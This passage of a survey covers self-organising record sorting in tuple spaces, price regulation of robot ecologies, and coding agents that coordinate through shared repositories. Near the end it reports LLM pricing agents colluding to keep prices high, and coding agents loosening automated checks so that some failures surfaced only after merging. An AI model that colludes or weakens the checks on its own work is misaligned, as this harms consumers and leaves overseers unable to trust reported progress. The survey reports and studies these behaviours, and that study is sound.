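Suppose space 1 holds 60 invoices and 40 orders, and space 2 holds 30 invoices and 70 orders. The helper at space 1 has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of reading an invoice in its own space and an order in space 2. It then sends an order to space 2, which is the right direction. It has a 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% chance of reading the opposite combination and sending an invoice the wrong way. In the remaining 46% of cases it does nothing. Right moves are 3.5 times as likely as wrong ones, and this advantage grows as the spaces become better sorted. If both spaces are half invoices and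 half orders, moves in either direction are equally likely until chance creates a small difference, which the rule then amplifies.

The measure of order is entropy. For space *j* it is

*H*ⱼ = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log₂(1/*p*ᵢⱼ) / log₂ *k*

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the share of kind *i* among the records in that space, *k* is the number of kinds, and the sum runs over the kinds present. A space with only one kind has an entropy of 0, and a space with equal numbers of every kind has an entropy of 1. With four kinds, a space divided equally between two of them has 0.5. The entropy of the whole system, *H*, is the average over all spaces. If there are as many spaces as kinds, an average of 0 means that every kind has its own space.

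In the 2008 simulation, each of four spaces started with 25 records of each of four kinds, for a total of 400 records and an entropy of 1. The helpers finished sorting the records after about 3,000 attempts. In the run that Gardelli and colleagues plot, two kinds competed for the first space until about step 1,000, when one became more numerous.

Nobody can tell the helpers to put the invoices in space 3, but it may be possible to influence where the invoices end up. The 2007 simulation started with 580 unevenly distributed records, and each kind gathered in the space that had held the most of it at the start, or in one of two spaces tied for the most. This was a single run, but the result fits the arithmetic of the rule. A person who wanted the invoices in space 3 could therefore put many of them there at the start and leave the helpers to gather the rest.

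### Tuning the rule before building the system

Gardelli and colleagues recommend designing such systems in three stages. The designers first write a formal model, usually by adapting a pattern from nature, then simulate it, and then adjust its rules and parameters until the simulation shows the behaviour they want. If that takes unrealistic parameter values, they try another model. Gardelli and colleagues see no general way to derive local rules from a desired global result, so designers use simulation to look for rules that produce it. For example, they can't directly order the records to be sorted, but they can test which instructions to the helpers lead to that result.

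In 2007, Gardelli and colleagues tuned the rate at which each helper worked. With constant rates, helpers at sorted spaces kept making useless attempts. In the tuned version, the helper at space *j* works at a rate of *rH*ⱼ/*H*, where *r* is the standard rate, *H*ⱼ is the entropy of that space and *H* is the entropy of the whole system. The total effort stays the same but shifts to the messier spaces. Sorting was complete by step 3,000 instead of step 4,600, though this comparison rests on one run of each version. Calculating *H* also requires counting the records in every space from time to time, which the designers had chosen sampling to avoid.

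The second round of tuning dealt with a more serious problem. More thorough simulation showed that the 2008 rule, which had seemed to sort everything from any starting point, could get stuck. The table shows one state in which this happens.

| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space 2 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Space 3 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Space 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

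The entropy is only 0.125, but no helper can move anything. A helper sends a record only if it has just found the same kind in the other space, and kinds 3 and 4 exist only in space 4. The helpers at spaces 2 and 3 find the same kind in both places and leave it there. The 2007 tuning would make no difference, because it would assign all the work to the helper at space 4, which has nowhere to send its records. Similarly, the rule can't sort records that all start in one space, because the helper there would find nothing to read in the others.

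The solution was to add meaningless "noise" records, starting with one in each space. The helpers now behave as follows.

| Record read at home | Record read in the other space | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A | Kind B | Sends a B and removes one noise record at home |
| Noise | Kind B | Sends a B |
| Kind A | Noise | Sends an A |
| Kind A | Kind A | Adds one noise record at home |

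In the stuck state, the helpers at spaces 2 and 3 keep reading the same kind and adding noise. The helper at space 4 then sometimes reads noise in one of these spaces and sends it a record of kind 3 or 4. If both spaces have ten noise records, a reading returns noise 24% of the time in space 3 and 13% of the time in space 2, so space 3, the smaller one, receives more of the new kinds. Once it has some, the ordinary rule can take over. Noise also causes some wrong moves, but the noise disappears as sorting resumes.

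In further simulations, the system always escaped such states and reached full sorting, whatever the number of spaces. The noise slowed it only slightly. Gardelli and colleagues compare the method to simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that uses random disturbances to escape solutions that are good but not the best.

They also tested how much interference the sorting could withstand by starting with 400 sorted records in four spaces and having other agents move records at random. The system stayed at least partly sorted until there was more than about one random move for every two attempts by the helpers, after which the disorder kept growing. Designers who expected 200 random moves a second would therefore need at least 400 attempts a second. If the helpers share a computer with the tuple spaces, however, this extra work may slow down the service they are supposed to improve.

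### What simulation can and cannot guarantee

The stuck state shows the limits of simulation, since it did not appear in the first runs. A simulation shows how often something happens under the conditions the designers chose. Even if 300 independent runs all end in full sorting, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. A million runs would lower that upper limit, but only for the same conditions.

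The conditions are the harder part, because the designers don't know how other people's agents will behave. Gardelli and colleagues model those agents as random events with fixed rates. Real agents might write a thousand invoices at once, or all read from the same space. Self-organisation is supposed to help with cases that nobody anticipated, but the designers can simulate only the cases they think of.

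Gardelli and colleagues recommend further formal analysis for critical systems, for instance with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. A model checker would have found the stuck state, but only in a small model. With four records of each of four kinds in four spaces, there are about 1.5 million arrangements, which a computer can search easily. With 100 records of each kind, there are about 10²¹ arrangements. *On the Collective Sort Problem for Distributed Tuple Spaces*, a 2009 follow-up by Casadei, Viroli and Gardelli, still relied on simulations, which it describes as providing evidence of full sorting.

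General proofs about shared media are possible for simpler questions. For example, *AXIOMATIC SHARED-MEDIUM COORDINATION FOR STIGMERGIC SYSTEMS* (Paredes García, 2026) proves that two agents can never hold the same job if three conditions are met: agents can claim only open jobs, each claim records its owner in a single uninterruptible step, and releasing a job never creates a second owner. Unlike a simulation, the proof covers runs of any length, provided that actions happen one after another.

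The main results concern information that a simplified view of the medium leaves out. Paredes García compares a plain tuple space with a store that also timestamps each record. Someone can ignore the timestamps and still predict how the agents will respond only if states that differ just in their timestamps always produce the same responses. Otherwise, the view has to include enough extra information to distinguish the different responses, and the paper shows how to construct the smallest view that does so.

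This matters to a person who steers agents through a shared board. Suppose the board lists room 1 as dirty, but the robots ignore any entry more than an hour old. Without timestamps on the display, the manager can't see why no robot is going there. Marking each entry as fresh or stale would be enough, without the exact time. The theory also shows that a simplified view can't represent an action such as "overwrite this entry if it is fresh", because the same action sometimes changes the visible board and sometimes doesn't.

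The theory assumes that an agent always responds to the same observation in the same way. It therefore doesn't cover the helpers in collective sorting, which choose at random, or the cleaning robots from the invented example. It also doesn't cover agents that act simultaneously.

### Where people come in

Most of this work is about designers and agents, with little about the people who use or steer a running system. *Agent Environments for Multi-Agent Systems* (Weyns, Michel and colleagues, 2014) is a research roadmap from a workshop held ten years after the first one on the subject. It acknowledges that research from 2004 to 2007 had not explored the human role "very well", and it distinguishes four levels of human involvement.

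| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The system observes people and acts when necessary | A smart home that tracks residents' daily activities for health care providers |
| Interaction | People use the system continuously through their devices | An app for finding people nearby |
| Minimal intervention | The system asks a person only when it has to | Security settings that require knowledge that is hard to program |
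| Supervisory control | An operator steers an automated system from time to time | Air traffic control |

Only the last level clearly matches the operators in the swarm experiments. A person at the second level may strongly influence the system without trying to steer it, by adding data that agents respond to. Weyns and colleagues argue that it is not enough to model people as special agents or as part of the surroundings, but they leave open what should replace these models.

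The main example is SAPERE, a design for services that run on phones, sensors and public displays. Each device has a local tuple space, where every person, service or sensor has a record that describes what it offers and what it needs. A fixed set of "eco-laws" links matching records, combines related ones, spreads copies to neighbouring devices and deletes records that nobody uses. People add data and use what others have added.

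One application helps visitors to a shopping centre decide where to eat. A visitor's phone sends out a request for friendly company, which spreads from display to display among the restaurants. Each display queries its customers' phones to find out how well each customer matches the visitor, then combines the results and sends back a score. The visitor then chooses a restaurant. Nobody directs the visitor or the displays, but each choice changes who is sitting where, which affects the scores later visitors receive.

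The visitors can change only the data, because the same eco-laws apply on every device. The people who write those laws have a different and larger influence. If they made requests spread twice as far, for example, every visitor would see more restaurants and every phone would have to answer more requests. Weyns and colleagues describe how the application works but give no results from people using it, and they call for empirical research to test the claims made for designed environments.

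## Setting prices for robots that belong to other people

In the earlier cases, the people who wanted a result owned the agents or wrote programs for some of them. A city that wants less congestion owns none of the driverless cars on its roads. Each owner decides where a car goes and what software it runs, so the city can't set *g*, θ or π. It can still change tolls, traffic information and the roads, and the cars will respond in whatever way suits their owners. Unlike a mark on a shared map, a toll costs money, so it matters even to owners who don't care what the city wants.

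*Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies* (Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues, 2017) studied people in the city's position. A "highly automated robot ecology" is the paper's term for autonomous robots that have different owners and share resources or take part in the same activity. A regulator can't override these robots' decisions without the owners' permission. In three experiments with simulated cars and buildings, giving people more power to change prices, or more help changing them, sometimes made the results worse.

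### Two roads and a toll

If all agents do what is best for themselves, the total cost to the group can be higher than necessary. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost when all agents choose selfishly (in the worst stable outcome, if there are several) divided by the lowest possible total cost.

Suppose two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The first always takes one hour. The second takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the cars use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so all cars take it and need an hour. The average time in hours is

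*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*²

which is lowest when *x* is ½. Half of the cars then need 60 minutes and the other half 30, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

Selfish drivers won't keep to the even split, because anyone on the first road could save time by switching. A toll on the second road worth half an hour of a driver's time removes that incentive. Drivers then treat the second road as taking *x* + ½ hours, which equals the one hour on the first road exactly when *x* is ½.

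The right toll is the delay that one more car causes to everyone else. With 1,000 cars, an extra car on the second road adds a thousandth of an hour to each of 500 other trips, or half an hour in total. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026) extends this principle to roads where drivers can choose to pay for priority. If travel times grow linearly with traffic and each road's fee equals the delay an extra car causes to others, the price of anarchy falls to 1.

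The toll alone doesn't make the drivers better off. Those on the second road save 30 minutes but pay a toll equivalent to 30 minutes, and the others still need an hour. The whole gain, an average of 15 minutes per car, goes to whoever collects the toll. Drivers benefit only if the collector returns the money or spends it on something they want.

A toll worth 15 minutes, half the correct amount, would put three quarters of the cars on the second road and cut the average trip to just under 49 minutes, which is three quarters of the gain from the correct toll. A toll worth an hour would empty the second road and bring the average back to 60 minutes. To set the toll correctly, the city has to know what half an hour is worth to drivers, which might be $5 for one and $15 for another. According to *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026), a designer who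 knows enough about the system and the agents' preferences can calculate the best tolls of a given kind. Tolls based only on information about each road offer similar guarantees.

### Why a regulator may have to experiment

*Mechanism design* is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested agents produce the result the designer wants. Many mechanisms give agents a reason to reveal private information truthfully. Suppose several buildings want the last 20 litres in a shared tank. Each submits a bid stating what the water is worth to it, and the highest bidder gets the water but pays the second-highest bid. A building that values the water at $8, when the next bid is $5, pays $5 whether it bids $6, $8 or $20. It gains nothing by lying, and the designer doesn't have to know anyone's valuation.

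Shen and colleagues give several reasons why this approach often fails with robots that have different owners. Suitable mechanisms don't always exist, especially when agents come and go and conditions keep changing. Others take too much computation or require owners to reveal too much. The designer also needs to know what situations the robots can be in and what they can do, and auctions may not supply this information in time. The regulator therefore has to try out prices while the system runs and watch what happens. Operators of a swarm have an easier job in this respect, since they usually know the simple rules that all its robots follow.

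### Tolls for 300 driverless cars

In the first study, 300 simulated cars drove along one-way roads between four places (A, B, C and D). All but one road had room for 40 to 75 cars. Traffic slowed to 55% of top speed when a road was full, and to 16% when it held ten cars too many. On arrival, each car picked a new destination by comparing what it would gain from getting there with the expected travel costs and tolls. On average, the cars gained most from going to C, but the regulator could only find this out by observation.

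The regulators were 48 students and research staff at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi. Each had 25 minutes to get as many cars as possible through D. The toll on every road started at $0.50, and participants could set it anywhere from $0.00 to $0.99. The cars received each change immediately.

Half of the participants had cars that didn't learn. These cars always estimated travel times as if the roads were empty, so they reacted to tolls but not to congestion. The other half had cars that learned by updating their estimate for a road with the time they had just taken to drive along it.

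Shen and colleagues also varied the regulator's power. Participants with unlimited power could change tolls as often as they liked. Those with limited power had a budget that started at 30 cents and grew by 0.7 cents per second, and changing a toll by one cent used one cent of the budget. Once the budget was empty, saving up for a ten-cent change took about 14 seconds. Each of the four groups had 12 people, and Shen and colleagues also ran each kind of car 12 times with fixed tolls.

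Cars that didn't learn had the lowest throughput of all six conditions under fixed tolls. A limited regulator raised their throughput significantly above that of every other condition, and an unlimited regulator raised it less. When the cars could learn, the regulator's power made no significant difference. Under fixed tolls, they did much better than the cars that didn't learn, presumably because they learned to avoid crowded roads on their own.

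According to the slides for their conference talk, Shen and colleagues expected greater power to lead to better regulation. They attribute the opposite result to overuse. Participants with unlimited power changed tolls much more often, and many did not give the cars time to adjust. Operators make the same mistake when they command a flock too often. The budget forced the other participants to pause and watch, which Shen and colleagues think helped them understand the cars better.

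The evidence comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after the game. Among those whose cars didn't learn, 9 of 12 with limited power and 7 of 12 with unlimited power correctly named the cars' favourite destination, which is too small a difference to mean much. But 8 of 12 with limited power recognised that the cars weren't learning, and only 1 of 12 with unlimited power did. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. One in twelve is much worse than guessing, so the participants with unlimited power seem to have believed that the cars were learning, perhaps because their toll changes kept altering the cars' behaviour.

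This doesn't prove that the misunderstanding lowered throughput. All the cars used the same kind of program and received toll changes at the same moment, so a large change could send many of them from one road to another at once. Frequent changes might therefore lower throughput even if the regulator understood the cars perfectly. Explaining the cars' program to half of the participants beforehand would help separate the two causes.

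### Water prices for a robotic building

In the second study, 40 participants set water prices for a building with eight simulated tenants, whose devices ran the laundry, the dishwasher and other chores automatically. The tenants wanted 300 units of water a day, but the tank received only 180, all of it in the middle four of the day's six periods. The most valuable chores tended to come at the beginning and end of the day. As regulators, the participants had to save water for those chores by setting a price for each period.

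A chore's benefit to a tenant was its value minus the cost of its water. For example, a load of laundry worth 30 that uses 10 units of water brings a benefit of 10 at a price of 2 per unit, but a loss of 10 at a price of 4. Devices that didn't learn ran every chore that brought a benefit, as long as there was water. Learning devices could also move their tenant's whole schedule by up to five periods, based on water levels and prices on previous days.

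Regulators with limited power could make three small price changes a day, and those with unlimited power could make any number. Shen and colleagues compared the tenants' total benefit over the last five days of a 30-day simulation. With devices that didn't learn, limited power again did significantly better than either fixed prices or unlimited power. With learning devices, both kinds of regulator did significantly worse than fixed prices.

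Shen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of understanding devices that learn. A more specific reason may be the learning rule, under which each device expected the price in any period to be the same as the day before. If a regulator raised the morning price for one day, tenants could avoid the next morning, even if the regulator had already lowered the price again. The scoring may also have contributed. If the score subtracted what tenants paid, as the definition of benefit implies, a higher price lowered the score even when nobody changed their behaviour.

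Shen and colleagues conclude that simple robots with a limited regulator produced the best results, and they suggest that designers consider making robots' algorithms less complex or easier for regulators to understand. The traffic study supports their conclusion about simple robots. In the water study, simple devices with a limited regulator did significantly better than learning devices with any regulator, but Shen and colleagues report no significant advantage over learning devices at fixed prices, so keeping prices fixed for the learning devices may have worked just as well.

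### A forecast that did not help

The third study repeated the traffic game with 48 new participants and a warning system. A program simulated the next 20 seconds and coloured a road red if it expected too many cars there, or yellow if it expected the road to be at least three quarters full. It correctly predicted about 80% of changes.

The warnings made little difference in three of the four conditions. They significantly reduced throughput in the condition that had worked best, with limited power and cars that didn't learn. The table shows how many of the 12 participants in each condition answered the two questions correctly.

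| Cars and regulator | Favourite place, no forecast | Favourite place, forecast | Learning or not, no forecast | Learning or not, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning, limited | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| No learning, unlimited | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Learning, limited | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Learning, unlimited | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The drop from 9 to 3 fits the explanation that some participants relied on the warnings instead of learning the cars' preferences. A red road warned them of trouble but didn't show which toll to change. But a difference that large would appear by chance about once in 25 comparisons, and the table contains eight. The harm to throughput (*p* = 0.019) is also only one of four comparisons. The participants without forecasts came from the first study, so people were not randomly assigned to the two versions. The data provide good evidence that this forecast didn't help much,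 but weaker evidence that it did harm.

### How far the three studies reach

Shen and colleagues draw three principles from the studies. Regulators need more time to understand robots that learn, they need more power to test how such robots respond, and more power leaves regulators less time to understand them.

When cars learn, the regulator has far more to observe. Suppose, for illustration, that a road network can be in ten situations and the regulator can take five actions. If the cars don't learn, there are 50 combinations of situation and action to observe. If they do learn, and their response also depends on the regulator's previous two actions, there are 10 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,250. Nobody can try all of these in 25 minutes, and a regulator who changes tolls every few seconds may not see the effect of even one clearly.

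Shen and colleagues warn against generalising from their simulated systems, since the results could depend on the regulators' skill or the robots' algorithms. The simulations also lacked some of the variety that defines a robot ecology, in which different owners choose different goals and algorithms. In each condition, the robots either all learned in the same way or didn't learn. A real mixture would be harder to understand, but its robots might be less likely to all rush to the same road.

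The regulator in the experiment was one person with one clear goal. A real city council has to agree on a toll before changing it, and drivers can protest, vote or look for ways to avoid paying. The resulting delays might protect a city from the overuse seen in the experiment, but they would also slow down useful experiments.

### Tolls that adjust automatically

Software could change tolls more patiently than most of the participants did. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose a rule that repeatedly moves each toll part of the way towards the external cost of current traffic:

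new toll = (1 − β) × old toll + β × current external cost

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. In the two-road example, the external cost is *x* hours when a share *x* of the cars uses the second road. Suppose the cars settle completely after each change, so a toll worth *p* hours leaves a share of 1 − *p* on that road.

| Toll change | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |
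| First | 60 | 15 |
| Second | 0 | 22.5 |
| Third | 60 | 26.25 |
| Fourth | 0 | 28.1 |

With β at 1, the toll keeps swinging between zero and an hour, and all the cars switch roads each time. With β at 0.25, it approaches the correct 30 minutes. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if tolls change more slowly than drivers learn, any toll at which the process settles is socially optimal. For road networks, they show that the process reaches such a toll if it starts close enough. Using the rule requires knowing the traffic on each road and how travel time responds to it, but not how the drivers learn. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) presents an earlier design for networks that cars continually enter and leave.

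The proof assumes that each set of tolls leads to a single stable traffic pattern. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) shows that when drivers differ, tolls that track current traffic can leave it stuck in a worse pattern. Suppose that lorries and cars delay each other so badly that they should use separate roads, and that the lorries should take the northern one. If the lorries are currently on the southern road, tolls based on current traffic may keep them there, because any single lorry that moved north would delay the cars there. Tolls calculated from the best pattern would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to know that pattern in advance.

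*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) deals directly with the need to experiment. It distinguishes actions hidden from a regulator, which economists call moral hazard, from hidden preferences, which they call adverse selection. Participants in the traffic study faced adverse selection, because they could see every car but had to infer the cars' preferences. A regulator who always charges the toll that currently looks best may learn too little about preferences, but constant experimenting means repeatedly charging the wrong toll.

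*Regret* is a planner's total extra loss compared with one that knew the preferences from the start. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that this average can shrink towards zero even while the planner is learning preferences and steering. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), the planner varies its incentives at random and gradually reduces the variation, which is roughly what a sensible participant in the traffic game would have done. The proofs assume that agents respond in a known mathematical form, which a city can't take for granted.

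### Changing the agents' rewards

Learning agents can also cause problems for one another when no regulator is involved. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated selfish driverless cars that learn routes by trial and error. Such cars can take the equivalent of years of commuting to settle on good routes, or may never do so. The researchers then included the delay each car caused others in the reward it learned from. On a small network with two routes, this reduced the driverless cars' average travel time from 62–66 seconds to 57–59, and that of human drivers from 64–70 seconds to 51–52.

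The new reward resembles a toll, but it changes the cars' program, so a regulator would need the owners' consent or a law. Owners might agree, since their own trips also got faster. However, the network was a special case in which the best choice for each driver was also the best for everyone. The price of anarchy was therefore 1, and the new reward helped the cars find a good solution rather than overcome a conflict of interest. Calculating the reward also takes a lot of computation, because the simulation has to run again without each car in turn. With ten cars and two routes, covering every combination of choices would take 10,240 extra runs.

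The goals that owners choose for their cars affect everyone else on the road. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of simulated drivers with learning cars and gave the cars goals ranging from altruistic to malicious. The effect on other drivers varied greatly with the goal.

Researchers have also let software set the incentives. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), an automated planner sets taxes in a simulated economy for agents that keep learning and whose skills it can't observe. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for simulated workers, and the results are within 10 to 35% of those from a tax schedule based on economic theory. These experiments don't test Shen and colleagues' explanation, which is about how people divide their attention.

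### Penalties for software that sets prices

Language-model agents that sell things can end up keeping prices high without being told to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three ways to prevent this in a simulated market with two sellers. The first added to the agents' instructions a warning that someone was monitoring the market. The second subtracted a hidden penalty from their profits when prices stayed too high. The third added another seller that set random prices around the competitive level.

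The table shows the results for agents whose instructions stressed profitability. On the index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

| Intervention | Average index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty worked although the agents didn't know the formula and saw only that their profits fell. Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but it pushed prices below the competitive level, and a real regulator can't easily create a new company. With seven runs per condition and a single model, the order of the first three rows is plausible but not certain. Garra's main significance tests compare two sets of instructions, not the interventions.

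*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from 90 runs per condition with six combinations of models. Pairs of agents sold two products and tended to divide the market, each taking over one product. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% under a public system of warnings, fines and suspensions, with credits for good behaviour.

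The fines are meant to make the chance of punishment times its cost at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $100 per round and the system punishes it 20% of the time, the fine has to be at least $500. The agents also received a notice every round about their status, possible penalties and how to recover, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

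### When the owners are people

A price can have side effects when real owners respond to it. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Alberta with 202 privately owned electric cars. One group of owners received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours, mainly after 10 p.m. A second group received the same amount for all home charging but let an app schedule it before their departure time. A third group received no incentive.

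To find out what would happen if electric cars were common, Bailey and colleagues grouped the cars into imaginary neighbourhoods of ten, each with one transformer. The off-peak payment moved charging out of the evening peak, and overloads at that time fell by 70%. But many cars started charging together at night, and off-peak overloads rose by 133%. The highest load on a transformer was 24% above that of the group without incentives. When the app had neighbouring cars take turns charging, the highest load was 17% below that of the group without incentives.

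The two-road toll doesn't have this problem, because drivers notice when a crowded road slows down. The payment for charging a car at night is the same whether or not nearby cars are charging, so nothing discourages them all from starting at 10 p.m. A price that varied by street and by minute could in theory fix this, but Bailey and colleagues expect customers and regulators to resist it.

Payment still seems necessary. In *Show Me the Money! A Field Experiment on Electric Vehicle Charge Timing* (2025), financial incentives cut peak charging by 49%, while an appeal to the public good had no discernible effect. When the payments stopped, owners went back to their old habits.

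The app exercises explicit control over other people's property, with their consent. Owners could override it at any time by giving up that day's reward, but did so in only 44 of 5,743 cases. However, owners withdrew 20 of this group's 70 cars, compared with 9 of 70 in the off-peak group. Nine of the 20 withdrawals followed a software problem that forced owners to reset a password, so it is unclear how many owners objected to giving up control.

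## Coding agents that work through a shared repository

A software project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Language-model agents working on the same project affect one another through the code and notes they leave there. People can steer this work explicitly through an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns tasks and collects the results. They can also steer it implicitly by editing the repository's contents, which the agents read as they work. The people who run a repository often write the agents' instructions too, so they can combine the two methods.

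Experiments so far haven't shown that either explicit control or implicit cooperation is better in general. Orchestrators helped when agents would otherwise have known nothing of one another's tasks, and shared task lists helped when agents would otherwise have waited. Most of the arrangements that worked also had a rule that the agents couldn't easily ignore, such as one allowing only one agent to claim a task.

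### The objects that carry coordination

Most of the projects described here use git, a program that tracks changes to code, and many use GitHub, a website that hosts git repositories.

| Object | What it is | How it affects agents |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A reported problem or request, with its discussion | Agents that need work pick it up |
| Task list | Open, claimed and finished jobs | Agents see what is free |
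| Instruction file | Text that agents read when they start | It gives them goals and conventions |
| Commit | One recorded change to the code | Later agents build on it |
| Pull request | A proposed change that awaits a decision | Other agents review or correct it |
| Test | A program that checks one piece of behaviour | A failure points to work |
| Merge check | A condition for adding a change to the main code | It blocks changes that don't meet it |

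An issue or a failing test changes *o*, what the agent observes. An instruction file is an artifact that exerts explicit control, because it sets the goal *g* of every agent that reads it. A merge check determines whether an agent's decision takes effect, without changing the decision itself.

The idea is older than language models. *CodeCRDT* (2025), which applies it to coding agents that watch a shared state, names tuple spaces and the virtual pheromones of robot swarms as forerunners. Unlike these forerunners, coding agents can also write the instructions. In a project that OpenAI described in February 2026, three engineers working with its coding agent Codex merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and Codex wrote even the first version of the instruction file. Someone who wants to steer agents through such a file first has to find out what the agents have already put in it.

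### One change, from report to merge

Suppose about a dozen agents work on a command-line tool that crashes on file names containing spaces. Each agent starts once an hour, does one job and stops.

1. A testing agent finds the crash and files an issue with the command that causes it. It leaves a trace.
2. The maintainer, the person in charge of the project, labels the issue "urgent". A human edits an artifact.
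3. A coding agent reads the open issues, picks the urgent one and opens a pull request with a fix. It responds to two traces, one from an agent and one from a human.
4. The tests run automatically, and one fails on Windows. The coding agent reads the result on its next run and corrects the fix.
5. The maintainer comments, "Keep the old error message." A human commands.
6. A review agent reads the latest commit and approves it, and so does a human approver. Both approvals satisfy merge checks.
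7. A merging agent sees that all checks have passed and merges the change.

The label and the comment appear on the same website, but the label affects any agent that looks for work, whereas the comment is an instruction to whoever is working on this pull request.

This kind of coordination is slow. After the issue appears, the change must wait for at least four scheduled runs, two by the coding agent and one each by the reviewer and the merger. If each wait averages half an hour, that adds two hours. An orchestrator could avoid these waits by starting each agent as soon as the previous one finished.

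### A factory set up by one prompt

A *software factory* is a repeatable process for the fixes, tests and releases that turn a prototype into a product. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) proposes that two inputs are enough to coordinate one, as long as each task fits into a single pull request and can wait an hour. One is a set of agents that start on a schedule with standing objectives, such as finding bugs. The other is a shared board, such as GitHub, which is also the agents' only memory between runs.

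A developer gives a coding agent a prompt of about 1,400 words. The agent inspects the repository and asks the human once about the budget, the testing priorities and who may approve changes. It then opens a pull request with the proposed set-up, and turns on the schedules only after it has tested the controls and a human has approved them. The factory has eight roles. Two find problems (testing and performance), three fix them (implementation, automated checks and architecture), and two control which changes enter the repository (review and merging). The eighth, a manager, assigns tasks through the board and adjusts schedules within the budget. The manager is somewhat like an orchestrator, although the other agents start on a schedule rather than when the manager calls them.

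Humans stay involved after the set-up. For software that users install, each merge by default needs passing checks, an independent review of the latest commit and human approval. Agents also have to check a stop switch before every write. Jiang and Lysenko treat these controls as a separate layer that teams can adjust to the risk but can't leave out.

They have not yet evaluated the prompt. They based it on two factories they set up by hand at their company, Socket, and the results come from those factories.

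### Results from two factories

The first factory uses only scheduled agents and GitHub to maintain a command-line tool that applies security patches. The second uses continuously running services and a shared database of tasks to maintain the software that checks another system's patches.

| | Command-line factory | Patch-checking factory |
|---|---|---|
| Period observed | 15 days | 17 days |
| Problems resolved | 450 of 704 issues | 21 of 134 types of defect |
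| Cost per merged change | $17, from one day's data | $41 |
| Fixes that proved wrong | At least 25 of 450 | 3 of 14 that were replayed |

The table can't show which design is better because the two factories did such different work. In the command-line factory, the number of merged pull requests rose from 2.2 a day to about 35 as the agents arrived. But the agents filed 95% of the new issues, so the number of fixed issues partly measures how much work they found for themselves. Jiang and Lysenko call this *endogenous feedback*, meaning that a factory's agents change the product, the list of work and the tests that measure progress. Agents can appear to make progress by filing more issues, loosening tests or merging before anyone notices a mistake.

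There is some evidence of the second problem. Agents wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the automated checks, and seven of those 40 loosened the checks. For example, agents sped up the checks by moving slow tests to a nightly run, so some failures appeared only after the merge. Humans reviewed these changes, and Jiang and Lysenko found no sign of intentional gaming. The maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions.

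Human approval was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A second person approved 534 of 541 merged pull requests, about 36 a day on average, and one reviewer approved 502 without requesting any changes. On day 7, the team added an automatic merge queue, which rejected 29 failing pull requests from agents and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes.

The agents were better at catching mistakes after the merge. Within a day, 22 of the 25 wrong fixes had been reported, mostly by bug-hunting agents. Releases were slow enough that 14 wrong fixes were corrected before they reached users, but seven shipped uncorrected.

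None of this evidence suggests that asking the human once is enough. The maintainer changed the instructions about once a day on average. In the other factory, humans amended seven of the 21 fixes, and the operators stopped the agents on day 16. Jiang and Lysenko plan to run the prompt on new repositories and record whether people have to add an orchestrator or a separate task database.

### Experiments with and without an orchestrator

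*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. Single agents solved 52.2% of real GitHub issues, teams with an orchestrator 50.6%, decentralised teams 49.4% and teams whose members never communicated 44.4%. Each of eight models tried only 20 issues, so the orchestrated and decentralised teams differed by about two of 160 attempts. Both kinds of team took more than three and a half times as many reasoning turns as a single agent.

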